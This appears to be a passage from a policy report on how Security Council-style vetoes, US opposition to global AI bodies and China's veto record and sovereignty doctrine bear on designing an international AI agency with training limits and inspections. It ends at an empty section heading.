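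Ordinary members have some protection. The Board has no jurisdiction on their territory and cannot make them take part in a mission or stop them from withdrawing immediately. They also have a limited veto, since changes to the chapters on membership and governance need every member's approval as well as the chairman's.

Trump put the Board of Peace charter into effect without a Senate vote. The New American's *Trump "Ratifies" Board of Peace Charter in Davos* called this unconstitutional. The magazine fiercely opposes international organisations in general, but its complaint shows that a body under a Republican president's personal control does not satisfy every critic on the American right.

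China received an invitation to join the Board of Peace but did not sign at the founding ceremony. TRT World's *China pushes back on idea that Trump's 'board of peace' might replace* (2026) reported that China promised to defend an international system with the UN "at its core". The foreign ministry's statement, which Lokmat Times printed, neither accepted nor declined the invitation, though some outlets treated China's response as a refusal. Membership would have given China one vote in a body whose chairman could overrule it, whereas China already had a veto in the Security Council.

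When this administration could write the rules itself, as it did for the Board, it chose control over the agenda, the membership and the outcome, which goes well beyond the power to block decisions. It would have to accept less control in an AI agency where the United States and China held equal vetoes.

### The American position on AI bodies

The United States has opposed even AI bodies that cannot give orders. Early in 2026 the UN General Assembly approved a panel of 40 scientists, two of them American, to assess AI's risks and effects. The vote was 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against and China and most American allies in favour. According to Newsday, the American representative, Lauren Lovelace, told the Assembly that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". She also said the United States would not hand authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian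 governments might influence.

Of the official objections, a veto would most directly address the last, because the United States could block any binding decision that China wanted. But the United States voted against the panel even though it makes no binding decisions.

US officials later rejected new institutions more generally. In June, the State Department's Jacob Helberg dismissed the idea of a global governance framework and urged governments to treat AI as an opportunity (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). Before a meeting of the G20 group of large economies on 1 September, a White House official said the United States would press the other members not to create AI oversight bodies. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, observed that Washington was offering no rules of its own in their place.

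Three weeks later, twenty countries, including Germany and Canada but not the United States, called for a global body to oversee AI (Hallas, 2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*). The next day, Trump told the General Assembly that his government totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology, and he refused to stifle the growth of something "bigger than the industrial revolution" (Xinhua, 2026, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*).

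American companies were asking for the international oversight that Trump rejected. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, contrasted his speech with the plans of Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to seek such oversight at the UN that week. The heads of leading AI firms then urged the UN to set controls on their technology (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). At the Security Council, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios repeated Trump's position and saw no case for pausing AI development or restricting it through new global structures (Anadolu Ajansı, *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*).

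The agreement with China at the Washington summit on 25 September fits this position because the dialogue and incident channel have no authority over either government. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, described the channel as little more than a line between the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng, with no standing technical staff. The White House announced that both countries would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* still calls it AI.

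Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent hoped to build the channel for risk warnings and exchange standards for testing large models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). The main AI result he announced afterwards was an agreement that humans should be involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reported his view that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

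Bessent's position allows for shared rules on particular uses of AI, but it is hard to reconcile with a common cap on training, because a lead is valuable only if the leader can keep developing its models.

### Which objections a veto would answer

If a later president changed course and sent the MIRI draft to the Senate, the American veto would reassure senators who feared that foreign governments would tighten the limits to weaken American companies, order intrusive inspections or impose penalties for political reasons. That reassurance could decide their votes. Their fears would resemble the worries about troops in 1945, influence over seabed mining in 1982 and prosecutions of soldiers in 1998.

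A senator who objected to the draft's ceiling on training runs would gain nothing from the veto, because the United States could not lift the ceiling without Chinese consent. Only a higher ceiling, a reservation or easy withdrawal terms would meet that objection, and each would also weaken China's obligations under the treaty.

Senators who expected China to cheat would think vetoes made the draft worse, because China could use its veto to keep inspectors out of its data centres. They would want inspections that no single country could stop, perhaps with a US law like the 1998 one that lets a president turn inspectors away. China would then demand the same exception.

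The administration's current objection is more basic than any of these, because it does not want a global AI body to exist. A veto cannot directly address that objection. But if a president decided that such a body had become necessary, a veto might limit the political damage of supporting it, as the veto did for Truman in 1945.

China would also have to consider how long American consent would last. It might accept an American veto to secure American membership, and the next president might then withdraw the United States from the agency.

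## China's veto record and its doctrine of sovereignty

China has said little about how an AI agency should vote, so its conduct in the UN Security Council is the best guide to what it would want to block. The People's Republic took over China's seat from the government in Taiwan in October 1971, and by the end of October 2026 it had cast 22 vetoes. Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws's table *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (SCProcedure, 2025) lists 20 of them, and China cast the other two in 2026. The count excludes a veto by Taiwan's government in 1955 and the private ballots of 1981 in which China blocked a third term for Secretary-General Kurt Waldheim.

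| Subject | Years | Vetoes | Cast with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission of Bangladesh | 1972 | 1 | Nobody |
| Amendment on the Middle East | 1972 | 1 | Soviet Union |
| Observers in Guatemala | 1997 | 1 | Nobody |
| Peacekeepers in Macedonia | 1999 | 1 | Nobody |
| Myanmar | 2007 | 1 | Russia |
| Zimbabwe | 2008 | 1 | Russia |
| Syria | 2011–2020 | 10 | Russia |
| Venezuela | 2019 | 1 | Russia |
| North Korea | 2022 | 1 | Russia |
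| War in Gaza | 2023–2024 | 2 | Russia |
| Strait of Hormuz | 2026 | 1 | Russia |
| Experts monitoring sanctions on Iran | 2026 | 1 | Russia |

China cast only three of its 22 vetoes alone, the last in 1999. Moscow joined it in the other 19, and Moscow's veto alone would have defeated each of those proposals. China's votes may still have mattered, because Moscow might not always have wanted to veto alone. But China has very rarely blocked a proposal that every other permanent member was prepared to accept.

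### Taiwan, intervention and partners

China cast two of its three lone vetoes to punish governments for their dealings with Taiwan, which it regards as part of its territory. In January 1997 it vetoed sending military observers to Guatemala, which had diplomatic relations with Taiwan. The observers were to verify the ceasefire that ended Guatemala's civil war, and the other fourteen Council members voted for the mission. Ten days later, after talks with the Guatemalan government, China let the mission go ahead.

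Macedonia established diplomatic relations with Taiwan in January 1999. The next month China vetoed an extension for the 1,100 UN peacekeepers who were there to keep the wars elsewhere in the former Yugoslavia from spreading. China's official reason was that Macedonia had become stable and no longer needed them, but it was using the vote to settle a quarrel over Taiwan. The force's mandate ended within days, and in March NATO began bombing neighbouring Yugoslavia over Kosovo.

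A larger group of vetoes reflects China's opposition to outside intervention. In 2007 it blocked a draft that urged Myanmar's military government to free political prisoners, arguing that the country's problems were internal and did not threaten international peace. In 2008 it blocked an arms embargo on Zimbabwe and sanctions on President Robert Mugabe and members of his circle after a violent election. The 2011 intervention in Libya hardened China's position. China had abstained in March when the Council authorised force to protect Libyan civilians, and NATO's air campaign helped rebels overthrow the government. That October China cast the first of its ten vetoes on Syria. When it cast another in 2019, its ambassador, Zhang Jun, called for full respect for Syria's sovereignty and complained that the draft ignored China's core concerns.

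China has also used its veto to protect its partners. In 1972 it vetoed the admission to the UN of Bangladesh, which had just broken away from Pakistan, a Chinese ally. In 2022 it blocked new sanctions on North Korea. Its latest veto, in September 2026, defeated an American draft that would have kept UN experts monitoring the sanctions on Iran for another year. Eleven members voted for the draft and two abstained, and the sanctions themselves stayed in force (Lederer, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). Western envoys accused China and Russia of shielding Iran (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). Russia replied that the legal basis for the Council's discussion had expired a year earlier.

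These motives overlap, since China usually opposes outside interference with the governments it shields from sanctions. None of the motives explains the Gaza vetoes well. Those vetoes blocked American drafts, and in March 2024 China objected that the text did not clearly demand an immediate ceasefire.

The Iran vote is the most relevant to an AI agency because it concerned monitoring. The experts needed a new decision to continue, so a veto was enough to end their work. Russia had ended a similar panel on North Korea in the same way in March 2024, while China abstained. If an AI agency's members had to renew its inspectors' mandate every year, China could remove the inspectors by vetoing the renewal, without objecting to any particular inspection.

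### What China gains by abstaining

Between 2007 and September 2025, Russia cast 22 vetoes without China. By SCProcedure's tallies, China abstained on 20 of those proposals and voted for the other two, which concerned the wars in Sudan and Ukraine. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) lists climate change, Mali, Yemen and weapons in outer space among the subjects on which the two countries split this way.

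In March 2014 the Council considered a draft that rejected Russia's referendum in Crimea. A Chinese vote against the draft would have endorsed a breakaway region's right to choose its own state, an awkward precedent for a government that claims Taiwan, while a vote in favour would have condemned a partner. China abstained, and did so again in February 2022 after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By abstaining, it could keep its objections to both sides on record, and because Russia was going to veto the drafts anyway, China's vote would not determine whether they passed.

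Some abstentions have had more effect. In November 1990 China abstained on the resolution that authorised force against Iraq after its invasion of Kuwait, and its foreign minister met President George H. W. Bush in Washington the next day. China had been diplomatically isolated since the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and the United States was willing to grant the meeting in return for the abstention. China's abstentions on Libya in 2011 and on the Gaza board in 2025 also let through decisions that it could have vetoed.

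In an AI agency that required China's positive vote, China could not abstain without blocking the decision. The two-member council in the MIRI draft would also exclude Russia, so China would be alone whenever it blocked something the United States wanted. It has not cast a veto alone in the Security Council since 1999.

### Sovereign equality and a permanent veto

China traces its doctrine of sovereignty to the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which it agreed with India in 1954: mutual respect for sovereignty and territorial integrity, mutual non-aggression, non-interference in each other's internal affairs, equality and mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence. Xi Jinping restated much of this in his Global Governance Initiative of September 2025, which begins with the principle of sovereign equality. Under that principle, every state, whatever its size or political system, has the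 same right to take part in making international rules.

Chinese officials want the United Nations at the centre of that process. They contrast its universal membership with "small circles" of rich countries that write "house rules" and expect everyone else to follow them. This position also suits China, which has a veto in the Security Council and many supporters in the General Assembly but does not belong to the G7 group of rich democracies or to the American alliances.

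A permanent veto for five states is hard to reconcile with sovereign equality. One possible legal answer is that the Charter contains both, and every member accepted both when it joined. Another answer is that a veto can protect a weak state from intervention by strong ones, as China believed it was doing for Myanmar and Zimbabwe. But China also vetoed UN missions that the governments of Guatemala and Macedonia wanted, using a privilege they lacked to override their wishes about their own territory.

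Henry Huiyao Wang, who leads the Center for China and Globalization, a research institute in Beijing, takes a more self-critical view of the veto. In *Preparing the UN Security Council for Today's Challenges*, Wang (2025) accepts that the veto secured the participation of the powers that won the Second World War, but considers it a root cause of the Council's present paralysis. He proposes enlarging the Council to 21 members and allowing 15 of them, together with two-thirds of the General Assembly, to override a veto by a single permanent member. Two permanent members acting together could still block a resolution.

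Wang presents the change as a benefit to developing countries, and it may well be one, but it would affect the great powers very unevenly. The United States cast all 27 of its vetoes between 1990 and April 2026 alone, so every one would have been open to an override. Only two of China's 20 vetoes since 1990 would have been, because Russia joined the rest. China would lose little by giving up its lone veto as long as its partnership with Russia lasted. The United States would need Britain or France to vote with it reliably, but when it has used its veto to protect Israel since 1990, Britain has often abstained and France has voted for nearly every draft. The proposal is also a long way from adoption, since Security Council Report points out that all five permanent members would have to ratify any change to the veto.

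### What China has proposed for AI

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, and for respect for the sovereignty of countries that import AI. It opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain, a clear reference to American controls on chip exports. It also supports discussion within the UN of an international institution to govern AI. China (2025) was still submitting the text to a UN commission two years later. The text opens with a call for states to build consensus through dialogue and cooperation, and to give development and security equal weight.

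In July 2025 China released a thirteen-point action plan. Much of it concerns computing infrastructure, data, technical standards and help for developing countries. On safety, it proposes risk assessments, a shared testing framework and exchanging information about threats. It also backs the UN's scientific panel and dialogue on AI governance. The plan does not propose a ceiling on training runs or an inspectorate that could enter data centres.

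On the same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Officials called the UN the "main channel" for AI governance and the new body a "useful supplement", according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026, including China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Serbia and several African states. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed at the end of that month, including Iran and Vietnam.

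By 9 November the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify its founding agreement, according to a foreign ministry briefing reported in 第一财经's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China was still working to bring the organisation into operation and that it would concentrate on practical cooperation and training for the Global South.

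At the opening conference, UN Secretary-General Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China makes a similar argument, but the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute, is not among the organization's founders.

The organisation's decision rule remains unclear. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, summarises the agreement's aims, principles and headquarters but not its voting rule. Its phrase "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits" would suit a consensus rule, which would give each of the 38 founders a veto. But China has used similar language about bodies with very different rules. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment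 Bank, which it launched in 2016, China holds about 26% of the votes and can block the most important decisions alone, because they need 75%. At the New Development Bank, which it founded with Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa, the five founders started with equal shares and none has a veto. The voting rule matters less in a body that mainly offers training and technical help, because its members would have little reason to fear its decisions.

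### Decisions that China would want to block

In the 2023 initiative and the 2025 plan, China does not ask for a veto in an AI agency. Its stated policy is that states should have equal rights, the UN should lead, and no bloc should hold back another country's technology. Any list of decisions on which China would demand a veto can only be inferred from that policy and its record.

China would probably want to approve each inspection of a sensitive data centre on its territory, or at least to exempt military sites. This is the safest inference because non-interference is central to its doctrine, and in the test-ban negotiations it feared that inspectors would harass and spy on it.

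Taiwan is almost as certain to be a point of dispute. Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so an agency that tracked chips would need their records and might want Taiwan to take part. China would probably demand control over the admission of members and observers, or a clause limiting membership to UN member states. The Guatemalan and Macedonian cases suggest that China would hold up unrelated work if the agency treated Taiwan as a state.

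China would also want some power over penalties, especially cuts to its chip supply. Despite its opposition to sanctions, it voted for a series of UN sanctions on North Korea between 2006 and 2017 and on Iran between 2006 and 2010, often after negotiating weaker terms. China might therefore use a veto over penalties mainly to shape their terms.

China's position on compute limits is harder to predict. It would surely resist a limit that preserved an American lead, because its 2023 initiative claims an equal right to develop AI. But it might welcome one that slowed the United States more than China. Its demand for a veto over new limits would depend on which country the next limit was likely to hurt, and that could change within a few years.

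### Bodies that China joined without a veto

China does not demand a veto in every international body. It joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984 and has a regular seat, with one vote, on its Board of Governors. In June 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3 to find Iran in breach of its obligations, with China voting against. China accepted the defeat and stayed in the agency. Fifteen months later it used its Security Council veto to end the monitoring of sanctions on Iran. Like the United States, China could accept being outvoted on the Board, partly because it could veto harsher penalties in the Security Council and its own weapons programme was exempt from inspection.

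The Chemical Weapons Convention is stronger evidence that China can accept intrusive rules. China ratified it in 1997 and admits inspectors to its chemical plants, although it could not block a challenge inspection on its own. China also gained from the treaty, which obliges Japan to destroy the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China during the Second World War. But no member has requested a challenge inspection, so China has not had to admit inspectors to a secret site against its will.

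Trade gave China its largest incentive to accept binding judgments, because it valued access to foreign markets more than the right to refuse such rulings. China negotiated for fifteen years to enter the World Trade Organization and joined in 2001 on stricter terms than most members, without the power to block a ruling against it by itself. After losing a case in 2014 over its export quotas on rare earths, metals that electronics manufacturers need, it abolished the quotas.

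China has been much less willing to let others judge it on territory and security. It voted against the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court in 1998 and has never joined. It ratified the Law of the Sea Convention in 1996, and in 2006 it used an option in the treaty to exclude disputes over sea boundaries and military activities from compulsory arbitration. When the Philippines brought a case anyway, China refused to take part. It declared the tribunal's 2016 ruling void but remained in the Convention.

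This record contradicts the claim that China will join an international body only if it has a veto. China accepted majority decisions where membership brought large benefits or where the rules did not cover its most sensitive assets. Advanced AI, which both governments treat as a source of military and economic power, is closer to the subjects on which China has refused outside judgment. China might accept an exemption like the one it used in the Law of the Sea Convention instead of a general veto. But if the exemption covered military data centres, it would protect the sites where the United States would most expect to find a hidden training run.

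## How the Security Council veto has been used since 1946

China has cast a small share of the vetoes. By the end of October 2026, the five permanent members had cast 323 vetoes and blocked 267 proposals. There are more vetoes than blocked proposals because members can veto the same proposal. One that Britain, France and the United States all veto, for example, counts as three vetoes and one blocked proposal.

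The count leaves out votes against proposals that would have failed anyway. On 30 October 2026 the United States voted against a Russian draft on Western Sahara, but it did not need its veto because only three members had voted in favour (Lederer, 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated in*).

The table adds the three vetoes of September and October to the totals in The Procedure of the UN Security Council's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), which run to 7 April. It leaves out two private votes on choosing a Secretary-General, in 1953 and 1996, because no official record names the states responsible. Security Council Report includes both, so its count reached 320 by the end of 2025. The vetoes are divided by period using the list of vetoed drafts in the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council*. The Council numbers its resolutions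 in order, and it adopted number 2823 on 23 June, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

| | 1946–1989 | 1990–1999 | 2000–October 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 114 | 2 | 42 | 158 |
| United States | 67 | 5 | 22 | 94 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| China, including one veto by Taiwan's government | 3 | 2 | 18 | 23 |
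| France | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| All vetoes | 232 | 9 | 82 | 323 |
| Proposals blocked | 194 | 9 | 64 | 267 |
| Resolutions adopted | 646 | 638 | 1,539 by 23 June 2026 | 2,823 by 23 June 2026 |

Before 1990, vetoes blocked about one proposal for every three resolutions the Council adopted. They blocked one for every 70 in the 1990s and have blocked about one for every 25 since 2000.

### From membership to Gaza

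The Soviet Union cast most of the early vetoes, many of them to keep countries from joining the UN. Sievers and Daws count 51 Soviet vetoes of applicants, some of which applied several times (*Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace and*, 2025), while Security Council Report counts 37. Moscow objected that Western states were unfairly keeping out the socialist governments of Eastern Europe, and it blocked countries such as Italy, Ireland and Japan in return. In December 1955 the two sides settled most of the dispute with a bargain that admitted sixteen countries.

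The United States cast its first veto in March 1970. In the UN's first two decades it could usually outvote the Soviet Union, but decolonisation brought in dozens of new members that often opposed American policy. From 1970 to 1989 the United States cast 67 vetoes, while the Soviet Union cast about a dozen. Many of the American vetoes protected Israel. Others, often cast with Britain and France, protected white-minority governments in southern Africa. The three countries together blocked ten draft resolutions on South Africa and Namibia between 1974 and 1981, although they let through an arms embargo on South Africa in 1977. Britain and France last used the veto in December 1989, when they helped the United States block criticism of its invasion of Panama.

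The decline in the 1990s followed the end of the Cold War, when Russia was weak and China was cautious. The Council adopted almost as many resolutions in that decade as in the previous 44 years. Vetoes became more common again after 2000, especially after the Syrian civil war began in 2011. Russia has since vetoed 18 drafts on Syria. It has also vetoed four drafts and two amendments on Ukraine, including a 2015 proposal for a tribunal on the shooting down of a Malaysian airliner. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, the United States vetoed six drafts and one amendment on the war in Gaza, as well as Palestine's application for UN membership. In 2024 vetoes blocked seven drafts, the most since 1986.

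Vetoes blocked three proposals in the first ten months of 2026. In April, Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution on protecting ships in the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had largely closed after the United States and Israel attacked it in February. In September, they vetoed a proposal on the Iran sanctions experts, and in October Russia alone vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara.

### The hidden veto

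A low count of vetoes can mean that the permanent members agree, or that other governments weaken proposals or never put them to a vote because they expect a veto. This deterrent effect is called the hidden veto.

The number of resolutions the Council adopts helps to show whether a low number of vetoes reflects agreement. In the 1990s the Council had few vetoes and adopted many resolutions, which suggests agreement. In the first half of 2026 it had one vetoed draft but adopted only 14 resolutions. It had adopted 44 in all of 2025, the fewest in a year since 1991. Only eight of the 14 (57%) were unanimous, compared with 84% of resolutions between 2014 and 2023. The Council also issues presidential statements, which need the support of all fifteen members. It averaged 22 a year from 2011 to 2020 but issued only two in the first half of 2026, and members gave up on at least five others. Some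 of the fall in activity had other causes, though. The Council met less often on Gaza after endorsing a ceasefire plan, and some missions had closed.

Veto statistics count a vetoed draft as one failure, without showing what its sponsors had already conceded, and they omit drafts that never reach a vote. Two drafts on the Strait of Hormuz illustrate both gaps. Gulf states had wanted authority to use force to reopen the strait, but the sponsors removed it from the first draft, according to *Russia, China veto UN resolution on reopening Strait of Hormuz* (AFP, 2026). *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution aimed at reopening the Strait* (Lederer and Amiri, 2026) reports that the sponsors weakened the text repeatedly in the hope that Russia and China would abstain. Both vetoed it anyway. Bahrain and the United States then prepared a draft on clearing mines from the strait, which apparently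 had 138 co-sponsors. Russia and China had concerns about it, and the sponsors never asked for a vote.

Researchers have tried to measure the hidden veto by comparing the first version of a draft resolution with the text that reached a vote. This can exaggerate the effect, because a sponsor that expects cuts may ask for more than it wants. Researchers have also used interviews and archives, which can reveal why a government dropped a proposal, but diplomats may blame a likely veto for a draft that had too few votes to pass anyway.

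Another method is to compare the world's conflicts with the Council's response to them. In the first half of 2026, the Council did not vote on any draft about Ukraine, Sudan, Myanmar or the occupied Palestinian territory. The political scientists Kyle Beardsley and Holger Schmidt statistically analysed international crises between 1945 and 2002 and found that the severity of a crisis predicted the UN's involvement better than the interests of the permanent five did. This is evidence against the view that the great powers keep whatever they dislike off the agenda. But involvement can mean anything from a discussion to a military force, and a hidden veto may do more to weaken the response than to prevent one. No method yet gives a reliable count of the proposals lost to hidden vetoes.

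An AI agency could make its hidden veto easier to see by having its technical staff publish each proposed limit before governments negotiate over it. Outsiders could then compare the recommendation with the result.

### Two investigations that lost their mandates

In August 2015 the Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. OPCW inspectors could already establish whether a chemical attack had happened but had no mandate to assign blame. The new team, which the OPCW ran jointly with the UN, blamed Syrian government forces for three chlorine attacks and Islamic State for a mustard gas attack. Russia, Syria's ally, still agreed to renew the mandate in November 2016.

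In April 2017 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed more than 80 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint team from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons investigated who was responsible. On 24 October, two days before the team was due to report, Russia vetoed a one-year extension of its mandate, saying that the Council should see the report first. The report blamed the Syrian government. Russia called the investigation unsound, partly because the team had not visited the town. In November it vetoed two more extensions, one for only thirty days, and the mandate expired.

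In June 2018 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, none of whom can veto such decisions, replaced the team by voting 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself assign blame. The OPCW's new investigators published their first findings in April 2020 and held the Syrian air force responsible for three attacks. The veto had therefore delayed further findings by more than two years but had not prevented them.

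The other investigation concerned North Korea. From 2009 a panel of experts reported to the Council on how countries were carrying out or evading UN sanctions on its weapons programmes. By early 2024 the panel was examining reports that Russia was buying North Korean arms for its war in Ukraine, which would breach the sanctions. Russia wanted the Council to review the sanctions themselves every year. When the Council did not agree to this, Russia vetoed the panel's renewal on 28 March. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April.

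That October, eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up their own monitoring team. It can publish evidence, but it has no UN mandate, and neither Russia nor China takes part. Governments that distrust the United States can dismiss the team's reports more easily than those of a panel that all five permanent members had approved.

Russia had accepted both investigations at the start and turned against them when they threatened its ally or itself. Each mandate had an end date, so Russia could close the investigations by vetoing their renewal. The North Korea sanctions had no end date, so they remained in force, and the United States could veto any decision to lift them. The veto therefore protected the sanctions but let Russia remove the people who checked whether countries obeyed them.

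Vetoing a renewal can also produce a result that no one proposed. The American draft on Western Sahara would have ended the UN peacekeeping mission there in April 2027. It won 11 votes, according to Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026), but Russia vetoed it and then failed to get a one-year extension passed. The mission's mandate expired the next day, six months sooner than under the American draft.

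A member can also hamper monitoring without casting a veto. The Council chooses the heads of its sanctions committees by consensus, as a single package. Russia and China refuse to recognise the committee on Iran, so no committee had a head in the first half of 2026. The Council's monthly presidents did only the committees' most urgent work.

### Ways around a deadlock

When North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council because Taiwan's government held China's seat. The Council recommended that UN members help South Korea repel the attack, then asked them to put their forces under American command. The Soviet Union called these decisions illegal because it had been absent. It returned in August, and in September it vetoed the next American draft on the war. No permanent member has repeated the mistake, so an AI agency could not count on a rival's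 absence to get a decision through.

The United States and its allies then turned to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Uniting for Peace resolution of November 1950 lets the Assembly take up a threat to peace when disagreement among the permanent five prevents the Council from acting. The Assembly can meet within 24 hours and recommend collective measures, including force in some cases. Any nine Council members can refer a matter to it, because the referral is a procedural vote, which cannot be vetoed. The Assembly can also call a session itself. Its recommendations need two-thirds of the members present and voting.

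The Security Council has referred eight crises to the General Assembly after vetoes blocked its own action. The first referral came in 1956, after Britain and France vetoed draft resolutions on the attack on Egypt, in which they were taking part. The Assembly called for a ceasefire and created the UN's first armed peacekeeping force, but the United States was also putting heavy financial pressure on Britain. In February 2022 the Council referred Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the first referral in forty years. The Assembly deplored the invasion and later recommended a register of the damage, which the Council of Europe set up, but Russia kept fighting.

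Under this procedure the Assembly can only recommend. It has recommended force once, for Korea in 1951, and lawyers still disagree about whether the recommendation added anything to the Council's decisions. The Assembly can also set up investigative bodies outside this procedure. In December 2016 it created one to collect evidence on Syria for future trials. That body could preserve what others gave it, but Syria had no duty to let it in. An AI agency might use a similar body to preserve evidence during a deadlock, but that body would have no right to enter a data centre.

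Coalitions can go further and use force if they have the means, with or without the Council's authorisation. In 1990 the Council authorised an American-led coalition to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia without authorisation, because Russia and China had reservations, and in 2003 the United States led an invasion of Iraq, also without authorisation. Chesterman (2025), in *Untied Nations?*, points out that Council authorisations in the 1990s already depended on some state's willingness to lead. Bypassing the Council also did lasting harm, since Vladimir Putin later cited Kosovo as a precedent for his own military campaigns. With an AI agency, coalitions would be an option mainly for the United States and China, which would already have vetoes.

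### The defence of the veto

Defenders argue that a body without vetoes would have done worse. In 1945 the great powers said they could not be expected to act to keep the peace under decisions they had opposed. The veto lets them stop the Council without leaving it. It also prevents a majority from ordering sanctions or war against a nuclear power, which could turn a local conflict into a catastrophe. Russia has argued that the veto should push members to compromise, and blames many failed votes on sponsors who force a vote to embarrass an opponent. Vetoes did help produce one compromise, the membership bargain of 1955.

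No permanent member has left the UN, and none has fought a nuclear war with another. It is hard to know how much the veto contributed to either outcome. Japan, Germany and Italy all left the League of Nations despite having vetoes there. Nuclear weapons gave the great powers a strong reason to avoid war whatever the Council did. The Council has also never had an army, because no state agreed to put forces under its command.

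The vetoed drafts on Hungary in 1956, Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Ukraine in 2022 called on Moscow to withdraw its troops, but none authorised force against it. Most other vetoes concerned third countries or UN membership. The argument about nuclear war supports a veto over coercive measures against a great power, so it covers few of the vetoes that states have cast. Because of the hidden veto, however, cast vetoes are incomplete evidence. Nobody would have bothered to propose military action against the Soviet Union, which could have vetoed it.

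The Korean War is the closest thing to an experiment in how the Council acts without a Soviet veto. While the Soviet Union was absent, the Council backed a war against a Soviet ally, and by the end of 1950 American troops under the UN flag were fighting Chinese ones. That supports the warning from the veto's defenders. But the Soviet Union returned to the Council instead of leaving the UN, and the war did not spread beyond Korea. Historians could use Soviet records to find out whether Stalin considered leaving and how much the veto influenced the decision to return.

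Russia has responded in different ways to censure in bodies where it has no veto. In 2022 it left the Council of Europe when it was about to be expelled, and gave up its seat on the UN Human Rights Council after the General Assembly suspended it. It stayed in the International Atomic Energy Agency, although the Board of Governors passed resolutions that year against its seizure of a Ukrainian nuclear plant. These cases suggest that a great power may tolerate criticism from a majority, at least where it values the body's work, but they cannot show whether it would accept an order to shut down something it considers vital.

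## Charter rules that limit the veto: procedural decisions and a state's own disputes

Under the UN Charter, the Security Council's five permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions, and a Council member that is party to a dispute must abstain from some of the votes on it. Both limits have proved weaker than they look because the Charter does not say who decides when they apply. An AI agency with a limited veto would face the same problem.

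Article 27 of the Charter contains both limits. Its second paragraph covers procedural decisions, and its third covers all others and ends with the rule on when a party to a dispute must abstain. Decisions needed seven votes instead of nine until the Council grew from eleven members to fifteen in the mid-1960s.

### What counts as procedural

The Charter does not define a procedural matter. It groups a few articles under the heading "Procedure", including those on the Council's rules, its subsidiary bodies and the outsiders it may invite, and leaves the rest to practice. The United Nations' *Article 27*, an official study of the Council's early votes, works backwards from the results. If a proposal passed although a permanent member voted against it, the Council must have treated it as procedural. By this test, a permanent member cannot stop the Council from:

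- putting a subject on its agenda, or removing one from the list of matters before it
- choosing the order in which it takes up subjects and proposals
- suspending or adjourning a meeting
- inviting a government or an individual to speak
- calling an emergency session of the General Assembly.

These powers guarantee a hearing but little more. In January 2022 Russia tried to stop a public meeting about its troops on Ukraine's border. Ten members outvoted Russia and China, and the meeting went ahead but produced no decision.

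The boundary between procedural decisions and those subject to the veto has also moved. In September 1947 nine members voted to ask the General Assembly for recommendations on fighting along Greece's borders, and a Soviet veto defeated the request. In September 1960 the Council called an emergency session of the Assembly on the Congo by eight votes to two. The Soviet Union objected that this decision also required unanimity, according to a later volume of the United Nations' *Article 27*, but the session went ahead.

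### The double veto

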